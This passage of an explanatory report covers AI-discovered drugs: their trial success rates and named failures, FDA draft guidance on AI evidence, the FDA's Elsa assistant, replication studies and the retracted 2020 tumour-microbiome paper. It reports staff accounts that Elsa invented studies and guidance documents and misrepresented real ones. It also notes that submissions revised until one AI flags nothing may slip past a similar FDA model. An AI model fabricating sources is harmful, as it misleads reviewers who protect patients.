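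| Drugs | Success in Phase I | Success in Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered molecules, 2024 estimate | 80–90% | About 40% |
| AI-enabled programmes at small companies (Roland) | 75% | Similar to other small companies |
| Industry average (BioSpace, citing PitchBook) | 40–65% | 29% |
| All drugs (AIAIAI.FYI, citing the FDA) | About 70% | About 33% |

The size of AI's advantage in Phase I depends on the comparison. A rate of 75% is hardly better than the FDA's general figure of 70%. Roland describes the advantage as substantial, and his comparison is fairer because it matches companies by type and size. But his comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because companies that use AI may also choose easier diseases or better-known targets.

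The apparent advantage in Phase II was never well established. According to BioSpace, AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials at the time of PitchBook's analysis. If those were the Phase II trials, four successes would fit a true success rate from about 15% to 70%, a range that easily includes the industry average. The 2024 estimate also relied on the pipelines of companies that had built their business on AI, so it provided little evidence about AI at large drug companies. Roland later found no difference in Phase II, a more cautious conclusion, but his group of programmes was also fairly small and had too few Phase III results to analyse.

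Company decisions can make these rates even harder to interpret. IntuitionLabs notes that Bristol Myers Squibb dropped one AI-designed drug as part of a cost-cutting plan, and that Absci stopped funding its bowel-disease antibody after encouraging early data and looked for a partner. An analyst might count either drug as a failure, even though no trial had shown that it didn't work.

Good results in Phase I and ordinary ones in Phase II make sense given how companies use AI. Roland found that most of the programmes used it to design a molecule for a known target, and fewer used it to find the target. Better design can make a molecule safer and easier for the body to absorb, which helps in Phase I. A well-made molecule will still fail in Phase II if its target has little to do with the disease. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports on a peer-reviewed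 paper that similarly found AI had become good at identifying candidates but had done little to show that they would work in people. That paper called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited".

### What the failures looked like

BenevolentAI, a London company, tested an AI-proposed target with its eczema drug BEN-2293. The company's software links facts from papers and databases into a large network, and its results suggested that blocking a group of nerve-growth receptors would relieve eczema. BenevolentAI tested the drug, which patients apply to the skin, in a 28-day Phase IIa trial with 91 adults. In April 2023 it announced that the drug was safe but had missed its goals for both itch and inflammation. A month of treatment per patient was enough to show that the drug did not work as intended. It is less clear whether the target was wrong, because the drug may not have blocked the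 receptors well enough in the skin.

Verge Genomics used its AI platform to find VRG50635, a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Damaged nerve cells release a protein called neurofilament light chain into the blood, so Verge expected a working drug to lower the protein's level. In a Phase Ib trial, the level rose. Measuring it let Verge abandon the drug before a large trial, without waiting to see how long patients lived. The company has since shifted from developing its own drugs towards partnerships. PharmaVoice lists VRG50635 among the field's high-profile setbacks.

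DSP-1181, which many call the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, is the clearest example of how long a failure can take. The British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner spent less than 12 months on the early research, which usually takes four and a half years. Phase I began in January 2020, and in January 2022 the partner disclosed that it had dropped the drug, saying only that it "failed to meet the study's criteria". Learning that the drug had failed therefore took about twice as long as designing it. Exscientia's chief executive later said that his company had only designed the molecule and the partner had made the clinical decisions. So little has been published about the trial that other researchers can learn almost nothing from it.

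A trial can leave a company unsure about a drug. The Utah company Recursion tested REC-994 in people with clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. In Phase II, these lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. Recursion still dropped the drug in May 2025, along with two others, and PharmaVoice describes its results as disappointing. Someone who saw the 50% figure early on might have been as hopeful about REC-994 as many people now are about rentosertib.

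People use the AI label even for drugs that AI did not design. Recursion licensed its most promising remaining candidate, REC-4881, from Takeda after AI suggested it could treat an inherited disease that fills the bowel with precancerous growths. The growths shrank by a median of 43% in three months, but the result comes from 12 patients in a trial without a placebo group.

### Can trials simply sort out the bad candidates?

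Human trials stopped all of these drugs before they reached the market. This supports the view that the backlog is little cause for concern, because companies can test as many AI-designed candidates as they like in trials and use the results to decide which to pursue. Strict selection before trials might also reject good drugs, since many useful ones looked doubtful at first.

But trials can harm patients. Schrödinger, a company whose software combines physics and machine learning, stopped testing its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after the treatment contributed to two deaths in Phase I. People with a fatal disease who join one trial may also lose the chance to join a better one. Taking part can still be reasonable, but only if the trial has a fair chance of helping them or producing useful knowledge.

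The number of trials could become a problem even if AI improves success rates. Suppose 100 ordinary candidates enter Phase I, half succeed, and 29% of those also succeed in Phase II. That makes 50 Phase II trials, with about 15 successes and 35 failures. If AI raises the Phase I success rate to 75% and the Phase II rate stays the same, there will be 75 Phase II trials, with about 22 successes and 53 failures. Seven more drugs would succeed in Phase II, which is progress, but hospitals would have to run 50% more Phase II trials. At 100 patients per trial, companies would need to recruit 7,500 patients instead of 5,000. If AI also doubled the number of candidates, hospitals would have to run 150 Phase II trials, three times the original number.

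In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares Phase II to a toll booth with one slow lane, where a Ferrari waits as long as a Toyota. He also discusses an essay by Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who believes in AI but expects an abundance of new drug candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problems.

Data on trial capacity partly support this worry. The IQVIA Institute found that trials took longer overall in 2025. In the United States, the number of sites running Phase I trials for the most common type of lung cancer fell by 44% between 2020 and 2024, according to a study presented at an American Association for Cancer Research meeting (AACR, 2026). This measure is narrow, and the remaining sites may treat as many patients as before if they are larger, but patients who live far from them will still find it harder to take part. The IQVIA Institute also reports faster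 recruitment for cancer trials in 2025, so capacity is not shrinking everywhere.

Money is less scarce, but much of it goes into designing drugs. Primack and Rychlewski put venture investment in AI drug companies at more than $40 billion this decade. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, received about 87% of the sector's disclosed venture funding in the first half of 2026. Isomorphic had not tested a drug in people by the middle of that year. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that Phase II and III trials cost the most. He fears that AI will help mainly with statistics and paperwork, and much less with opening trial sites and enrolling patients.

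Trials therefore reject bad drugs reliably, but testing a long list of candidates this way is expensive. Companies can reduce the cost of each failure by choosing measures that show early whether a drug is working, as Verge did with its blood test. This is harder for lung fibrosis, where 12 weeks of breathing tests in 71 patients could not distinguish a large benefit from none.

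## The FDA: rules for AI evidence and AI used by its own reviewers

Even a drug that does well in trials needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company can sell it in the United States. FDA staff examine whether the drug is safe, whether it works and whether the company can manufacture it to a consistent quality. The molecule's origin matters much less. For example, the pending decision on zasocitinib will depend on its trials and manufacturing, whether or not it counts as an AI-designed drug.

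This is a sensible way to divide the work, because a bad reason for choosing a molecule harms nobody if good trials show that the drug is safe and effective. But it makes the trials very important, and the FDA is starting to ask for fewer large ones. According to *Remarks for Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS) Annual Meeting Plenary* (Abdoo, 2026), Marty Makary, then the commissioner, wanted to replace the usual two pivotal trials with one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

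Suppose half the drugs that reach this stage work, a trial detects 90% of those, and 2.5% of useless drugs pass by chance. About one passing drug in 37 would be useless after one positive trial, and about one in 1,300 after two. Adding confirmatory evidence to a single trial would make up some of the difference, depending on how good the evidence is.

### When an AI model's output counts as evidence

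The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft guidance from January 2025, covers AI models whose output a company uses as part of its evidence. For example, a company may use a model to predict a drug's toxicity and avoid some animal studies, or to sort through reports of side effects. The guidance excludes drug discovery. It also excludes office work, such as drafting a submission, that does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It therefore does not cover the AI that chose rentosertib's target and molecule, but it would cover a model that measured scarring on patients' lung scans if Insilico used the measurements as evidence.

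The central idea is the "context of use", which means the exact job a model does and whether other evidence will help answer the same question. A company has to show that its model is credible for that job. The FDA does not plan to certify models as good or bad in general.

The guidance illustrates this with Drug A, an imaginary drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The FDA's example covers only the first three of the seven steps, because the later ones depend on the details of each project. The last four entries in the table were invented to complete the example.

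| Step | Drug A |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Which participants can safely go home after a dose? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The model sorts people using baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and nothing else decides who goes home |
| 3. Assess the risk | High |
| 4. Plan the tests | Use participants from a separate trial; accept at most one reaction per 200 people labelled low-risk |
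| 5. Carry out the plan | The model labels 250 people low-risk, and none of them had the reaction |
| 6. Report the results and any changes to the plan | No reactions, but the true rate could be as high as one in 83 |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | Not yet, for this use |

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Both are high for Drug A, because the model alone decides and a participant could have the reaction at home, far from treatment. The FDA contrasts this with a camera system that checks whether vials of an injectable drug are filled to the right level. A wrong volume could also cause serious harm, but staff measure a sample from every batch, so the risk is medium.

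None of the 250 low-risk people in step 5 had the reaction, but the group is too small. If one low-risk person in 83 had the reaction, a group that size would still have about a 5% chance of including no cases. The company would need about 600 low-risk people without a single reaction to meet its own limit. Checking predictions that the model makes almost instantly therefore takes hundreds of patients.

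Under the guidance, the company could instead improve the model, add a safeguard such as a nurse's visit, or have a doctor assess each participant too, so that less depends on the model. It could also choose a less risky use. The same model might be adequate for deciding which hospital patients nurses should check most often.

### Nearly two years as a draft

The guidance was still a draft in June 2026. Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*, reports that the FDA was reviewing more than 1,400 comments as it worked to finalise it. It appears to have still been a draft in early December. Even a final version would not be binding, since companies may use another approach that meets the legal requirements. The delay still matters to a company planning a trial of several years, because the FDA's expectations could change before the trial ends. Searches for the final version may also need a new term, because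 the FDA (2026) now calls AI "Super Intelligence" under an executive order from September.

The main development since the draft came in January 2026, when the FDA and its European Union counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), jointly published ten principles for using AI in drug development. Like the FDA's draft, the principles call for a clear context of use and checks in proportion to the risk. They also cover data governance and monitoring a model over time, since its accuracy may fall when patients or equipment change.

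The two regulators therefore agree on the basic approach, but the principles are too broad to show how many participants a company needs to test Drug A's model. The EMA is working through its own AI plan, which includes policy, data analysis and staff training. At a meeting covered by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, one speaker called the EU's AI rules the most comprehensive of any jurisdiction. Such rules may give companies clearer answers but take more work to follow.

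Companies have not waited for final rules. When the draft came out, the FDA had received more than 500 drug and biological submissions with AI components since 2016, according to Sleep Review. By May 2026 the number was over 1,000, according to Abdoo. If the two counts cover the same kinds of submission, the FDA received about as many in 16 months as in the previous nine years. The counts do not show how much extra work this caused, because the role of AI may vary from central to minor across submissions.

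### Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant

The FDA's own staff also use AI. In June 2025 the agency launched Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, for all employees. The FDA said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code. It also said staff were already using Elsa to speed up scientific evaluations and reviews of trial plans, but did not say how much time this saved.

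Employees disagreed about how well Elsa worked. Within days of the launch, Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, reported that some found it accurate and others got wrong answers. In July, CNN interviewed six current and former employees. Some had found Elsa helpful for meeting notes and summaries, according to Gizmodo, but three said it invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One employee didn't trust its answers unless there was time to check them, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*.

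NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* describes a similar problem with the FDA's own rules. A reviewer said that Elsa had made up guidance documents, and that one quotation was so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for its source. The reviewer stopped using Elsa for letters to companies when those letters cite guidance.

A spokesperson for the health department, which oversees the FDA, told NOTUS that all models like Elsa "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training. NBC Palm Springs (2025) reported that Makary said staff did not have to use AI tools. He also said that most used Elsa for organisational tasks, such as finding studies and summarising meetings. This is only partly reassuring, because an invented study could mislead a reviewer who uses Elsa to find studies.

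These accounts come from a few employees, most of them anonymous, and describe an early version of Elsa. They give no error rate. An invented study is fairly easy to catch because a search for it turns up nothing, but misreporting a real study's result is more dangerous because a reviewer has to read the paper to notice the error.

Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, reports that the FDA has since replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. In May 2026 the agency released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 FDA data sources. Staff can now use Elsa to search the agency's files, create their own agents and analyse numerical data. The FDA says that human experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output. If they do, they will save much less time than the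 software's speed suggests.

FDA officials gave more detail at a conference that month. Turow (2026), in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, writes that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for a review, and that AI has greatly reduced this. But one official, Steven Musser, warned that the tools do not judge the quality of evidence. A tool might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, even if the three were better studies. It might also give a different answer if asked the same question again.

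The only accuracy figure in Turow's account is 98%, for redacting confidential information from documents before their release. An accuracy figure for summaries of trial evidence would be far more useful for judging Elsa's effect on drug reviews. The FDA may already be able to produce one, because the officials also described a system for testing AI output against the agency's own data.

They also acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about drug promotion, although the FDA had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement. This gives outsiders some reason to want evidence for the agency's other assurances, including the one about human verification.

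### Fewer staff, but how much delay?

Checking Elsa's output takes experienced people, and the FDA has lost many of them. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some the next month, according to Athni. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 posts were open in November 2026 and quotes a lawyer who does not expect the shortage to end soon.

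The agency's leadership has also been unstable. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Makary resigned in May 2026 and that his acting successor's resignation took effect on 4 December. The chief AI officer has left too. In July, a former FDA official who had worked on the draft guidance said it was unclear who was leading the agency's AI work (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* reports that the agency has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI. That appointment may settle who leads the work.

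We cannot tell from the empty posts how much longer reviews now take. Bilodeau reports that companies find it harder to deal with the agency, but that could mean slow replies to questions rather than late decisions. The average review time of about 1.3 years given earlier is for drugs approved in the decade to 2020, so it does not measure the effect of the cuts.

That figure puts an upper limit on the time faster reviews could save. If reviewers spend half their time gathering information and AI made this instant, a review would at best take half as long. That would save about eight months, or 6%, of the 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval. The real saving would probably be smaller, since Elsa cannot inspect a factory or make a company answer questions sooner.

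The FDA might save more time by changing how it receives trial results than by speeding up its reviews. In April 2026 it announced two trials whose data it will receive as they come in, part of a move towards trials without breaks between phases. The gap between rentosertib's Phase IIa and Phase III trials lasted 25 months, three times the largest saving from a faster review. Companies also use these gaps to raise money and plan the next trial, so receiving data continuously would remove only part of the delay.

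AI-designed drugs have not yet caused a surge in applications for approval, because so few have completed Phase II. The FDA is late with its rules for AI evidence, but there is much less reason to think that AI has overwhelmed its reviewers. A surge could still come in a few years, when more of these drugs finish their trials, and the agency will need time before then to hire and train people.

### Would AI make the check faster or weaker?

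Faster reviews matter a great deal to patients with serious diseases. Athni gives the example of a reviewer who must search earlier submissions, trial evidence and injury reports to assess a new surgical implant. These records used to be in separate systems, and HALO could let the reviewer search them all at once. If the reviewer finds the same evidence sooner this way, patients benefit without losing anything.

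AI could also make reviews more thorough. Robert Califf, who led the FDA under two earlier administrations, told NOTUS that AI could take over tedious tasks and leave reviewers more time to look for fabricated data. He was enthusiastic but wanted ongoing evaluation and protection against conflicts of interest with AI companies.

One argument against relying heavily on AI is that FDA reviewers may be the last people outside the company to examine the full evidence before doctors start prescribing its drug. Athni warns that one mistake in retrieving or combining data could spread through a whole review. Reviewers who mostly read summaries may also lose the skill to notice such mistakes. Sudden job cuts would make both problems worse.

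The effect depends largely on how reviewers use the tool. Suppose a reviewer who reads the evidence misses 10% of serious problems and an AI system misses 20%. If they work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, only 2% of problems will get past both. If the reviewer reads only the AI's summary, at least 20% will get through, twice as many as if the reviewer had read the evidence without AI.

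The AI tools used by companies and by the FDA may well make related mistakes. Turow advises companies to run submissions through AI before filing them and fix whatever the FDA's tools are likely to flag. This should remove many honest mistakes. But if a company revises a document until one AI model flags nothing more, a similar model at the FDA will probably flag little, even if a serious problem remains. Journals face the same difficulty when authors and peer reviewers both use AI.

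The FDA could measure much of this without waiting for new drugs, because it has files on many past applications, including some for drugs that later turned out to be harmful. It could give reviewers old applications to assess, half with Elsa and half without, then compare how long they took and how many of the known problems they found. The test should use confidential files where possible, because a model may have learned about the famous cases from public documents.

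## Replication projects and a retracted cancer study

FDA reviewers examine a company's trial data before a drug goes on sale. Most laboratory papers get no comparable check after publication, even though Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos all draw on them for ideas and evidence. Two large projects have measured how often published results hold up when other scientists repeat the experiments. One is the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, whose replications took an average of almost four years each, and the other covers biomedical research in Brazil.

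### How the projects chose their experiments

For the cancer project, Errington and colleagues selected 53 of the most cited and most widely read laboratory papers on cancer from 2010 to 2012. They picked experiments from each paper that supported its main conclusions. They published a plan for each replication in advance, then hired university facilities and commercial laboratories to carry it out. The original authors helped a great deal with some experiments, but for about a third they gave no help or never replied.

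For *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative sampled papers at random instead of starting from the most influential ones. It chose experiments that used one of three common methods: a colour test for living cells, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. Each replication had to cost less than about $1,300 and use materials that anyone can buy. The Initiative assigned every experiment to three laboratories, which worked from the published methods without knowing the original result.

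| | Cancer project | Brazilian project |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 53 influential papers, 2010–2012 | Random sample, 1998–2017 |
| Experiments planned | 193 | 60, each in three laboratories |
| Experiments completed | 50 | 56, of which 45 had a valid replication |
| Period | 2013 to 2020 | 2018 to 2025 |
| Completed per year | 6 or 7 | About 8, or 6 counting only valid ones |
| Cost per completed experiment | About $53,000 | About $3,700 |

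The Brazilian cost is the project's total budget divided by its 56 experiments. The organisers gave that budget as about $208,000 in eLife's *Reproducibility*. The cost is low partly because the experiments were simple, and it probably leaves out most of the scientists' salaries. According to eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research*, the organisers expected results in 2021, but they posted the first version in April 2025. The project was delayed when laboratories closed during the pandemic and suppliers delivered materials late.

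Together the two projects completed about 14 experiments a year. Kosmos writes up about that many discoveries in four overnight runs. With more money, more laboratories could work at the same time, raising the yearly total, but each replication would still take about as long.

The yearly total also leaves out much informal checking, because many biologists repeat a result before they build on it and never publish the outcome. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which more than 75% of responding biologists had failed to replicate another laboratory's result. An AI system that searches published papers would probably miss most of those failures.

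### How often the results held up

No single test determines whether a replication has succeeded. A new experiment may find a much smaller effect in the same direction, or an effect of similar size that is too uncertain to be statistically significant. Both teams therefore used several tests. The figures for the cancer project cover effects that the original papers reported as positive and gave numerical results for.

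| Test of success | Cancer project | Brazilian project |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the same direction | 79% | – |
| Statistically significant effect in the same direction | 43% | 20% |
| New estimate within the original's margin of error | 43% | 29% |
| Original estimate within the replication's margin of error | 18% | – |
| Original estimate within the range expected from several replications | – | 44% |
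| At least half the replications significant | – | 22% |
| At least half the laboratories judged their replication a success | – | 42% |
| Original and new data significant when combined | 62% | – |
| Success on at least half the tests used for an overall verdict | 40% | 27% |

The 79% is less impressive than it looks, because chance alone would put half the effects in the same direction. The 62% also comes from a lenient test, which counts the original result as part of the evidence. The 43% for significant effects is more informative. Errington and colleagues calculated that about 87% of their replications should have reached significance if the original results were accurate. Seven of the 97 effects were significant in the opposite direction. Original findings of no effect did better, and 12 of 15 passed most of the tests.

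Effects were also smaller in the replications. In the cancer project, the median effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. In Brazil, the original experiments typically found an 80% difference between the treated and untreated groups, and the replications found 8%. A drug developer who relied on the original figures would greatly overestimate many of these treatments, even when the effect is real.

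The lower success rates in Brazil do not show that Brazilian research is worse. The cancer team studied famous papers and asked the original authors for advice, while the Brazilian laboratories had to fill gaps in the published methods on their own. Laboratories in other countries might do no better under the same conditions, but nobody has repeated the project elsewhere.

Earlier efforts had also found low success rates. Errington and colleagues cite reports from the drug companies Bayer and Amgen, which confirmed 25% and 11% of the promising studies they examined but published few details. A research institute also retested more than 100 potential drugs for the nerve disease ALS in mice, and none worked. Eight of them had already failed in human trials with thousands of participants. Repeating the mouse experiments first might have spared many of those patients a useless treatment.

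### Why a failed replication can leave the question open

A replication can miss a real effect by chance. Suppose a published result has a 64% chance of being true, the positive predictive value in the earlier example where a tenth of the tested hypotheses were true. If a replication with 80% power then fails, the result still has a 27% chance of being true. With 50% power, that chance is 48%, so the failure is weak evidence against the result.

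Replications often have less power than planned. Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to detect an effect of the published size, but published estimates tend to be too large. A small study is most likely to reach statistical significance when chance exaggerates the effect, and journals favour significant results. If the real effect is half the published size, a replication designed with 80% power has only about a 29% chance of detecting it.

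Low power explains only part of the failures. When the Brazilian team counted only the 35 experiments whose replications had enough power, the share with a significant effect in the same direction rose from 20% to 26%. In the cancer project, the p-values of the failed replications were spread widely instead of clustering just above 0.05. That is roughly what one would expect if most of those effects did not exist.

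Experiments can also go wrong for practical reasons, such as cells growing badly or a chemical behaving differently from the original batch. The Brazilian laboratories departed from their registered plans in 95% of the replications, and a committee that did not know the results rejected 53 of the 143 as invalid. Excluding those 53 barely changed the success rates.

The Brazilian team contrasts its "one-shot" replications with normal laboratory practice, in which scientists adjust a method until it succeeds. A single attempt with a fixed plan may miss a real effect because the method needs practice. Repeated adjustment may produce a false effect, since a scientist who knows the expected answer may stop adjusting once it appears. The team suggests letting laboratories run a pilot experiment before committing to a plan.

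People are tempted to explain away a failed replication once they have seen the result. When the cancer team planned to test a drug on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, it could not get all the original cell lines. Reviewers of the plan raised no concern about using others. After the replication found no significant effect, reviewers pointed to the different cells as a possible reason and wanted the team to call the result inconclusive. They may have been right, but someone would have to test that explanation too.

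The Brazilian team repeated one comparison from each paper, often an early experiment or a low dose, so a paper's main conclusion could still be correct even if a sound replication failed. A successful replication can also mislead, because both experiments may share a design flaw.

Before the replication experiments in Brazil began, 70 researchers predicted which results would hold up. Their predictions were too optimistic overall but correlated moderately (0.46) with the strength of the evidence that the replications later produced. Asking experts takes far less time than repeating an experiment, so laboratories could use such forecasts to decide what to replicate first, giving priority to important findings that experts doubt.

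### The 2020 study of microbes in tumours

A data analysis can be much quicker to check than a laboratory experiment, but someone has to check it. In March 2020, a team led by Rob Knight at the University of California San Diego reported in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, published in *Nature*, that most major types of cancer have their own mix of microbes, and that traces of microbial DNA in blood might reveal which cancer a patient has. The team's models were statistical classifiers trained on tables of numbers, not language models, and most appeared to be 95% to 100% accurate.

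The team had not collected new tumours. It used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of DNA and RNA sequences from 33 types of cancer, and worked in five steps:

1. Take the reads, which are short stretches of sequence, that did not match the human genome.
2. Compare them with a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes.
3. Count the reads from each genus, or group of related species, in each sample.
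4. Adjust the counts for differences between the centres that had sequenced the samples, a step called normalisation.
5. Train models to predict the type of cancer from the adjusted counts.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious because many of the microbes made no biological sense. The most useful one for recognising a cancer of the adrenal gland was Hepandensovirus, "a shrimp virus", as Steven Salzberg, who led the reanalysis, told Retraction Watch in *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA to cancer* (2024). Other models relied on microbes from seaweed and deep-sea vents, according to *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026). These implausible microbes did not prove that the models were wrong, so Salzberg's team re-examined the data.

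### Human DNA that looked like bacteria

The first error arose in steps 1 and 2. Matching reads to the human genome is imperfect, and Gihawi and colleagues found that between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads remained in the average sample, depending on the cancer. Many of the microbial genomes in the database were unfinished drafts, and some contained human DNA that earlier researchers had mislabelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so the software could match a leftover human read to a contaminated bacterial genome but had no human sequence to assign it to.

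In bladder cancer, the original study had found an average of 560,000 reads per sample from *Streptococcus*, a common group of bacteria, but Gihawi and colleagues found 36. For *Mycobacterium*, the number fell from 411,000 to 6. Among the bladder cancer counts of at least ten reads, 98.5% were at least ten times too high.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested their explanation on a single bladder tumour. They compared its reads with a database containing only *Streptococcus* genomes and got more than 1.4 million matches, 98% of which also matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database, the *Streptococcus* matches fell to about 11,000. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because changing one part of the database removed most of the false matches.

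A later reanalysis, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, covered 5,734 samples and 25 types of cancer. It also found that the original counts were often more than 1,000 times too high.

### How the cancer type got into the data

The second error would have ruined the models even if the counts had been right. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any reads from the shrimp virus, and it had two. But normalisation had turned the zeros into other numbers, and 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours received the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of the other samples had a value that low. A model could therefore identify 90% of the adrenal tumours from their value for this virus, although none of them contained it.

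Zhu and colleagues explain how this could happen. The sequencing centres handled different cancers, and one centre produced all the data on ten cancer types, including the adrenal tumours. If that centre's counts tend to be slightly too high, the software lowers all of them and raises those from another centre, so a zero from the first centre becomes a different number from a zero from the second. Because the centres handled different cancers, a model could then use these numbers to identify the cancer. Gihawi and colleagues could not determine exactly where the original calculation had gone wrong.

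To show the consequences, they first selected samples and microbes for which every original count was zero, so the data contained no information about cancer. Then they replaced the zeros with the values that normalisation had assigned and ran the original team's code. For the typical cancer, the resulting model found 94% of the tumours of that type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Of the 32 models, 14 did at least as well as the originals.

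### The authors' reply and the retraction

Knight's team defended its conclusions in February 2024 in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that nobody had given the normalisation software the cancer types. That doesn't rule out the error, because the sequencing centre could reveal the cancer type indirectly.

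Their better argument came from training separate models for each centre, so that the models could not use differences between centres to identify the cancer. The models worked about equally well on the original and normalised counts, and relied on similar microbes. But the original counts still included misread human DNA, which may differ between cancers because tumours gain and lose parts of their genome. Sepich-Poore and colleagues therefore repeated the work after removing more human DNA, including with their critics' method, and still found differences between cancers.

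They also argued that only about 1% of the genomes in their database contained human DNA, and that the critics had used a more complete human genome published after the 2020 study. But about 600 contaminated genomes can match a great many human reads. Although it is unfair to blame scientists for not using a genome that did not yet exist, they could have added an older version to the database. Zhu and colleagues note that the software's standard database includes a human genome.

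*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, after experts reviewed the criticism and the reply. According to the notice, some findings were affected and "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. Knight still maintained that the paper's major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

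Scientists still disagree about whether different cancers have different microbes. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, published in April 2026, compared data from Knight's team with data from its critics. For about 20 of 24 cancers, the two versions of the data resembled each other more than they resembled the data for other cancers. The paper concludes that the patterns reflect real biology. However, both versions came from the same collection of samples, so bacteria that got into the samples during handling could produce the same agreement. Repeating the comparison with new tumours would be a stronger test. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the matter unresolved.

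The retraction removes the main evidence that nearly every cancer has its own recognisable mix of microbes, but some tumours certainly do contain microbes. Human papillomavirus, which causes almost all cervical cancer, still appears clearly after the stricter analysis.

### The studies and companies that relied on it

Other papers had cited the study 610 times by the time it was retracted, according to Retraction Watch. A citation may be only a passing mention, so the number of papers that reused the data better measures the damage. Gihawi and colleagues counted more than a dozen such papers. One claimed that 15 microbes could predict survival in breast cancer, and its model included a microbe from hot deep-sea vents. Another reported that breast tumours from Asian, Black and white women contained different microbes.

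A third group had used the data to predict how patients would fare and respond to drugs. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin explain in *Retraction Note* that, after the *Nature* retraction, the group reanalysed its data with updated methods and could not reproduce its results. It then withdrew its paper. These follow-up studies could not independently support the original claim because they used the same faulty data.

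A later study of fungi in tumours contained similar errors. In one sample, it attributed 54,641 reads to a fungus that lives on human skin. Zhu and colleagues report that almost all of these reads matched two short stretches of the fungus's published genome that were actually human DNA. The public database removed those stretches in December 2023.

The 2020 study was also key to the founding of Micronoma, a San Diego start-up, and several companies tried to develop blood tests based on the idea. A faulty test could frighten healthy people or falsely reassure sick ones. A company would have to try the test on new patients before doctors could rely on it, and a model that had learned only quirks in old sequencing data would probably fail at that stage. The company would still have spent money and used patients' blood samples on an idea that a reanalysis could have ruled out.

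### Why the correction took four years

*Nature* retracted the cancer study 51 months after publishing it. Gihawi and colleagues had posted their reanalysis as a preprint on 31 July 2023, 40 months after the study was published, and the retraction took another 11 months. Salzberg told Retraction Watch that after downloading the data, his team found "almost right away" that something was badly wrong. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from waiting for the right people to look, and much less from the check itself.

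Other scientists could detect the errors because Knight's team had released its counts, normalised data and code, and because they could get the original sequences. If the team had published only its conclusions, critics could have pointed to the shrimp virus but not shown where it came from. The reanalysis also required unusual expertise, and Salzberg's laboratory had helped develop the software that matched the reads.

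Several checks could have caught the problem before publication, but two common ones would have missed it:

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Look up where the most important microbes live | Raises suspicion within minutes |
| Add the human genome to the database | Removes most of the false bacteria |
| Train models on samples and microbes with no reads | Exposes the faulty normalisation |
| Shuffle the cancer labels and retrain the models | Misses both errors |
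| Test the models on held-back samples from the same data | Misses both errors |
| Test new tumours alongside blank samples | Probably exposes both, but takes months |

Shuffling the labels is a standard test of whether a model has learned anything. Sepich-Poore and colleagues used it in their reply, and accuracy fell as it should. But shuffling breaks a cancer's link to an artificial value as well as to a real microbe, so accuracy would fall in either case. Testing on held-back samples has a similar weakness because those samples carry the same artificial values. The all-zero test works because it removes the biology, so any remaining accuracy must come from the processing.

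None of the first three checks requires a new experiment. Peer reviewers could have asked for them, though few have the time to run such analyses themselves. Zhu and colleagues attribute the errors partly to a gap between fields, since cancer researchers may not know how easily contamination can distort a study of microbes. Having a reviewer from each field might have helped, as might a rule requiring authors to explain why a model's most important features make biological sense.

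### What AI systems inherit from the literature

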